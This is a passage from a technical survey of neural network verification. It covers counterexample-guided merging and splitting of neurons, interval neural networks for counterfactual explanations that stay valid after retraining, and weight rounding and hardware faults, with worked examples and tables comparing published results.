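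This is only a sketch of how a rule for INNs might work, and it has not been tested on trained networks. The better-documented loops use merged networks with ordinary weights. Verifiers can also use spurious counterexamples without merging anything. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to help choose which ReLU neuron to branch on next, which means splitting it into an active case and an inactive case.

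### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

The 2019 framework of Elboher and colleagues has a complete refinement loop. It merges neurons, as an INN does, and uses counterexamples to guide the splits. An earlier loop by Pulina and Tacchella, from 2010, replaced the sigmoid function with a set of rectangles and refined them arbitrarily. It handled only a few dozen neurons.

The method assumes a network with one output and a property of the form "the output never exceeds c". Properties that involve several outputs need a few extra neurons to put them in this form. For example, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁, so the property "this neuron's output never exceeds 0" means that y₂ never exceeds y₁.

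The copying step described earlier makes each hidden neuron either "inc", if raising its value raises the output, or "dec", if raising its value lowers it. The step works backwards from the output. Raising a neuron's value raises the output through a positive weight into an inc neuron or a negative weight into a dec neuron, and lowers it through the other two combinations.

Merging gives each inc neuron the largest incoming weights in its group and each dec neuron the smallest, so the merged network's output is at least as high as the original's at every input. Any upper bound on the merged network's output therefore also holds for the original.

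In the example with h₁ + h₂ − h₃, this sorting would prevent the bad merge because h₁ and h₂ are inc and h₃ is dec. Only h₁ and h₂ can merge, which loses nothing. Sorting neurons by the signs of their outgoing weights before building an INN could similarly keep many weight intervals on one side of 0, although the copies would undo part of the reduction in size.

The order of merging makes no difference here either, since maximums and sums come out the same in any order. Elboher and colleagues also state the monotonicity result that each split lowers the merged network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original's. The drawback of using ordinary weights is that the labels depend on the chosen output and on which direction counts as unsafe. A new property may therefore need a new merged network, whereas one INN covers all properties.

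Their soundness lemma also omits a necessary condition, that incoming values are not negative. When a value is negative, a larger weight gives a smaller weighted sum. The caption of one of the paper's examples mentions this condition, but the lemma is stated for every input. In the |x| network, both hidden neurons are inc, with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Merging them gives 2 · ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, although the original network outputs 1. Later layers are safe because their inputs come from ReLUs, and shifting the network's inputs to make them non-negative would fix the first layer. Some ACAS Xu inputs can be negative, and the paper doesn't report whether its experiments accounted for this.

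### A refinement rule that can choose badly

To choose a split, Elboher and colleagues run the original and abstract networks on the spurious counterexample. For each incoming connection of each original neuron, they multiply the difference in weight between that neuron and its merged neuron by the difference between the two neurons' values. They separate the neuron with the largest product.

The paper's worked example has two inputs and three inc neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging all three gives (4, −1). At the input (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The scores are 3 · 3 = 9, 0 and 2 · 2 = 4, so the rule separates the neuron with value 1.

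This is a poor choice. If all three outgoing weights are 4, which fits the totals in the example, the true output is 28, but the fully merged network gives 48.

| Neuron separated | Score | Output after the split |
|---|---|---|
| value 1 | 9 | 36 |
| value 4 | 0 | 32 |
| value 2 | 4 | 40 |

Separating the neuron with the value 4 works best, because the other two can then share a much lower maximum. But this neuron scores 0 because it determines the maximum. The same holds for any positive outgoing weights that give the example's totals.

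The rule would fail in a similar way on the INN for h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The solver picks 2 for both the incoming weight and the merged value, which gives h₁ and h₂ a score of 1 each and h₃ a score of 0. The rule would separate h₁, then h₂, and end up with the original network, although separating h₃ would have been enough. The rule also ignores outgoing weights. That makes sense when merging only adds them up, but an INN loses precision in the outgoing weights too. These flaws don't affect soundness, since a bad split only wastes time.

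### How much time the loop saves

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with the verifier Marabou and gave each query up to 20 hours. They compared starting from a network merged as far as possible, down to at most four neurons per hidden layer, with starting from one where merging stops as soon as the merged network violates the property on some sample input. Contrary to their expectations, merging as far as possible was almost always faster, even though it may need more refinement. They used this starting point when comparing their method with Marabou run on its own.

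| ACAS Xu queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time on queries both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 properties on 45 networks (90) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s alone, 1,045 s with merging |
| Robustness to small input changes (900) | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s alone, 0.026 s with merging |

The median for the robustness queries strongly favours merging, but it excludes queries that only one tool solved, and merging solved 88 fewer than the other tool. The proof took almost no time when the merged network was good enough, but otherwise repeated refinement could take longer than analysing the original network directly.

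The final networks averaged 104 neurons in the robustness test, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. In the test with two properties they averaged 385, more than the original, but were still faster to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were faster because many of the original neurons remained merged.

Several later methods build on this framework. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) both start from its merging and splitting operations. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) presents the tool NARv, which records the dependencies between merging steps in a graph. NARv can undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it, a restriction much like the one on INNs built in stages. It undoes the permitted step that contributed most to the error at the spurious counterexample.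 Undoing one step may not remove the counterexample, so it can reappear in the next round.

In *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues describe ARVerifier, which compares neurons by their incoming weights, the overlap of their bounds and their values on sample inputs. These inputs come from an adversarial attack on the original network, so they are close to violating the property. ARVerifier gives priority to merging neurons in later layers and splitting those in earlier ones, because errors tend to grow as they propagate to the output. Like NARv, it makes at most two copies of each neuron instead of four.

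Liu and colleagues ran all three methods with the verifier Verinet on 336 problems, 186 from ACAS Xu and 150 from handwritten-digit classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They also report results for Verinet alone.

| Method | Problems solved | Total time | Average time on ACAS Xu | ACAS Xu neurons after the first merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verinet alone | 302 | 63,279 s | 6.2 s | no merging |
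| With Elboher and colleagues' method | 301 | 96,826 s | 83.8 s | 986 |
| With NARv | 306 | 65,152 s | 9.8 s | 274 |
| With ARVerifier | 315 | 51,445 s | 10.8 s | 267 |

With this faster verifier, merging loses its advantage on ACAS Xu, where all three merging methods take longer than Verinet alone. But the comparison is probably unfair to Elboher and colleagues. Merging as far as possible would leave at most 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network, so a starting size of 986 means that Liu and colleagues didn't use the faster of the two starting points.

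ARVerifier's advantage comes from the larger networks. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, it solved 15 of 25 problems under the larger of two image perturbations, compared with 10 for Verinet alone. But its first merged network for these problems had 1,473 neurons on average, only about 4% fewer than the original's 1,536 hidden neurons. Merging so few neurons limits the loss of precision.

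## Interval networks of the original size, used to cover changed weights

Interval weights can also be used without shrinking a network. If we keep every neuron and widen each weight and bias w to [w − δ, w + δ] for some small δ, the resulting INN covers every network of the same shape whose weights and biases all lie within δ of the trained ones. One proof then applies to all of these networks, which is useful if the weights may change later through retraining, rounding or faulty hardware. This construction also shows how INNs behave when their intervals are narrow.

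### Explanations that should survive retraining

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. A counterfactual explanation is a similar application that the network would accept, for example one with a better credit rating, and it shows the applicant what to change. Most methods look for the closest such input, which lies on or just past the boundary between rejection and acceptance, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the decision. If the bank retrains its network while the applicant improves their rating, the new network may reject the improved application.

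Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, use INNs to check that a counterfactual keeps its desired class under small weight changes. It passes if every network in the INN gives it that class.

Their follow-up paper, *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, has an example with a single neuron that accepts an application if −x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. It rejects an applicant with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, and the nearest counterfactual raises x₂ to 0.7. If each weight can change by δ, the worst case is −(1 + δ) · x₁ + (1 − δ) · x₂, so x₂ has to be higher:

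| δ | Possible sums at x₂ = 0.7 | Lowest x₂ that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | −0.014 to 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 1.05 |

If x₂ can't exceed 1, no value of x₂ passes once δ is above about 0.18. Above about 0.17, some networks in the INN accept the original application, so there is nothing left to explain. The 2022 paper excludes such values of δ, while the follow-up makes excluding them optional.

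### How the test works

Jiang and colleagues use the 2019 MILP encoding with a single point as the input and [W − δ, W + δ] as each weight interval. For a yes-or-no decision with one output, the solver minimises the output neuron's weighted sum, and the counterfactual passes if the minimum is at least 0. With more classes, the solver finds the lowest score of the desired class and the highest score of each other class. Both papers scale the input features to between 0 and 1, so inputs in that range meet the encoding's non-negativity condition.

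For a single input, the INN's outputs are exactly those of the ordinary networks it contains. If distance means the largest change in any one weight or bias, the INN contains exactly the networks within δ of the original. A counterfactual that fails the yes-or-no test is therefore rejected by some network within δ. Under other distances, the INN also includes networks more than δ away. For example, changing 100 weights by δ each gives a network at a Euclidean distance of 10δ, which the INN still includes.

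The test for several outputs can be stricter than necessary, because it compares their ranges separately. In the 2022 paper's worked example, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and each feeds its own output with weight 1. The connections to the other output have weight 0. Widening all weights by 0.1 and leaving the biases at 0 gives these values at the input (2.5, 2):

- The first hidden neuron lies in [0.05, 0.95], and the second is always 0.
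- The first output lies in [0.045, 1.045].
- The second output lies in [−0.095, 0.095].

The output ranges overlap, so the input fails the test for the first class. But both outputs depend on the same hidden value h. The first is at least 0.9h and the second at most 0.1h, so the first is always higher. A single MILP that minimises the difference between the two outputs would show this. With x₂ = 2, the published test requires x₁ to be above 2.57, although any value above 2.45 is enough.

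For networks with one hidden layer, the yes-or-no test doesn't need a MILP. When the input is fixed, each hidden neuron varies independently because it has its own weights, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the output. The 2022 experiments used only such networks, so interval arithmetic, which is much simpler, would have given the same results. The follow-up used two hidden layers, where neurons in the second layer share inputs and a MILP can give tighter bounds.

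### Validity after retraining

The 2022 experiments used four data sets, each divided into two parts. In the small-business and credit data, the second part comes after a known shift in the data, while the other two data sets were split in half at random. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on the first part and retrained it on growing portions of the second to see how far the weights moved. They then chose the largest δ for which at least 50 test inputs kept their class throughout the INN. Even at a tenth of this δ, almost none of the counterfactuals from standard methods kept their class throughout the INN, as expected for points so close to the decision boundary.

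They find better counterfactuals by repeating the search, requiring a more confident decision each time, until one passes. The table shows the effect on a method that finds the nearest counterfactual exactly. Distance is the total change in the scaled features.

| Data set | δ | Still valid after retraining: nearest | Still valid: passing the test | Distance: nearest | Distance: passing the test |
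|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0% | 100% | 0.049 | 0.212 |
| NO2 | 0.02 | 32% | 100% | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 4% | 100% | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 74% | 100% | 0.024 | 0.031 |

The retraining for this table used both parts of the data and could move the weights by more than δ, so the INN's guarantee may not cover the new networks. The 100% figures are experimental results for one retrained network per data set.

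### When the test becomes too strict

The follow-up tested networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons and retrained each one 15 times. The smaller of its two δ values was 0.02, the lowest at which all counterfactuals in a validation set survived retraining. The larger, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.091, was the average distance that the weights moved when the network trained further on 10% of the new data. Because this is an average, some of the networks trained this way lie outside even the larger INN.

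A method that doesn't use INNs shows how strict the test is. It comes from Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*. The follow-up measured how many of its counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining and how many passed the INN test:

| Data set | Valid after retraining | Pass at δ = 0.02 | Pass at the larger δ |
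|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 98.7% | 20% | 4% (δ = 0.061) |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 99.9% | 74% | 0% (δ = 0.079) |
| Consumer credit | 100% | 92% | 6% (δ = 0.091) |
| Home equity loans | 100% | 40% | 0% (δ = 0.04) |

At the larger δ, the test rejects nearly all of these counterfactuals, although almost all of them survive retraining. The MILP finds the exact minimum, so the unnecessary rejections come from the INN, which contains many networks that retraining is unlikely to produce.

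In the worst case, every weight moves by δ in the direction that hurts the counterfactual most. If a neuron has 20 inputs that all equal 1, this changes its weighted sum by 20δ. If the weights instead changed independently and at random by up to δ, the typical change would be only about 2.6δ. Retraining doesn't change weights at random, but there is no reason to expect it to move them all against one particular input.

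With the nearest-counterfactual method, raising δ from 0.02 to the larger, stricter value also made the change required of the applicant 1.5 to 2.7 times as large. Validity after retraining was already at least 99.8% at δ = 0.02, so it could rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. The time to find 20 counterfactuals rose from 1.3–19 seconds to 2.8–37 seconds on networks with at most 40 hidden neurons.

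Hamman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a network's weights can change a lot while its predictions hardly change. The |x| network from earlier is an extreme case. Swapping its two hidden neurons changes their incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, so an INN needs δ = 2 to cover both versions. Even with the biases fixed at 0, this INN can output anything from −4 to 12 at x = 1, where both versions output exactly 1. Retraining a network from scratch can rearrange its neurons in this way, so no useful δ is guaranteed to cover the result. The follow-up acknowledges that the distance between the old and new weights can then be arbitrarily large, so it chooses the smaller δ by experiment.

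### Rounding and hardware faults

Rounding is better suited to interval weights because the number format limits how far each weight can move. Storing weights with 8 bits changes each one by at most about 0.2% of the layer's weight range. *NNV3* reports a test of ModelStar with 8-bit weights on a five-layer digit classifier. With one of the later layers perturbed, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 remain undecided because the analysis over-approximates the outputs.

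Storing a whole network in 8-bit precision would round the weights in every layer, but perturbing several layers, or one wide layer, makes the star sets much larger and the linear programs slower to solve. ModelStar also covers only the rounding of weights, not the rounding that occurs during the network's calculations.

Some hardware faults change weights too much for narrow intervals to cover. Memristive hardware stores weights as electrical resistances, and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes faults in this hardware that leave a weight stuck at 0 or 1. To cover both faults, a weight of 0.3 needs the interval [0, 1]. If any weight might fail, every weight needs such an interval, and the INN then includes networks in which all the weights fail at once. For single faults, checking each faulty network separately would be more precise, but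 an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so this would mean up to 26,000 ordinary verification problems.

A fault can also affect several connections at once if they use the same stored weight, as they do in convolutional networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) represents this by letting several connections refer to one parameter. An INN gives each connection its own independent interval, which keeps the output bounds sound but makes them less precise. For example, if both inputs are 1, the output w · x₁ − w · x₂ is 0 for every w, but an INN with separate intervals of [0.9, 1.1] gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

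### Narrow intervals and merged ones

A width that works in a shallow network may be too large in a deep one. The earlier estimate was for layers of 50 neurons with random weights between −1 and 1. If about half the neurons are active, interval arithmetic multiplies the width of a narrow interval by about 12.5 per layer, while the neurons' values grow by a factor of only about 2.9. Relative to the values, the width grows about 4.3-fold per layer, so an uncertainty of 0.1% of a neuron's value would exceed the value itself after five more layers. A MILP may give tighter bounds, but a result for δ = 0.02 in a network with two hidden layers still doesn't show what width would work in a network as deep as ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu test of interval stars used a width of only 0.00001.

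Merged networks have far wider intervals than any of these. With the same random weights, the smallest interval containing all four weights between two pairs of neurons is about 1.2 wide on average, and the merging rule doubles this to 2.4. An 8-bit rounding interval for such weights is about 0.008 wide, or 300 times narrower. *NNV3* suggests that ModelStar could take its intervals from an INN, but the paper's experiments include no merged network. ModelStar's success at 0.2% is therefore little evidence that it would work on a merged network.

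The merging rule also accepts interval weights, so the two uses of intervals can be combined, although none of these studies tried it. One could widen every weight by δ and then merge the neurons, so that the small INN also covers every network within δ of the original. In the example with random pairs, δ = 0.02 would widen the average merged interval from 2.4 to 2.48. So if a merged INN were precise enough for a proof with some room to spare, the proof might also cover small weight changes with only slightly wider intervals.
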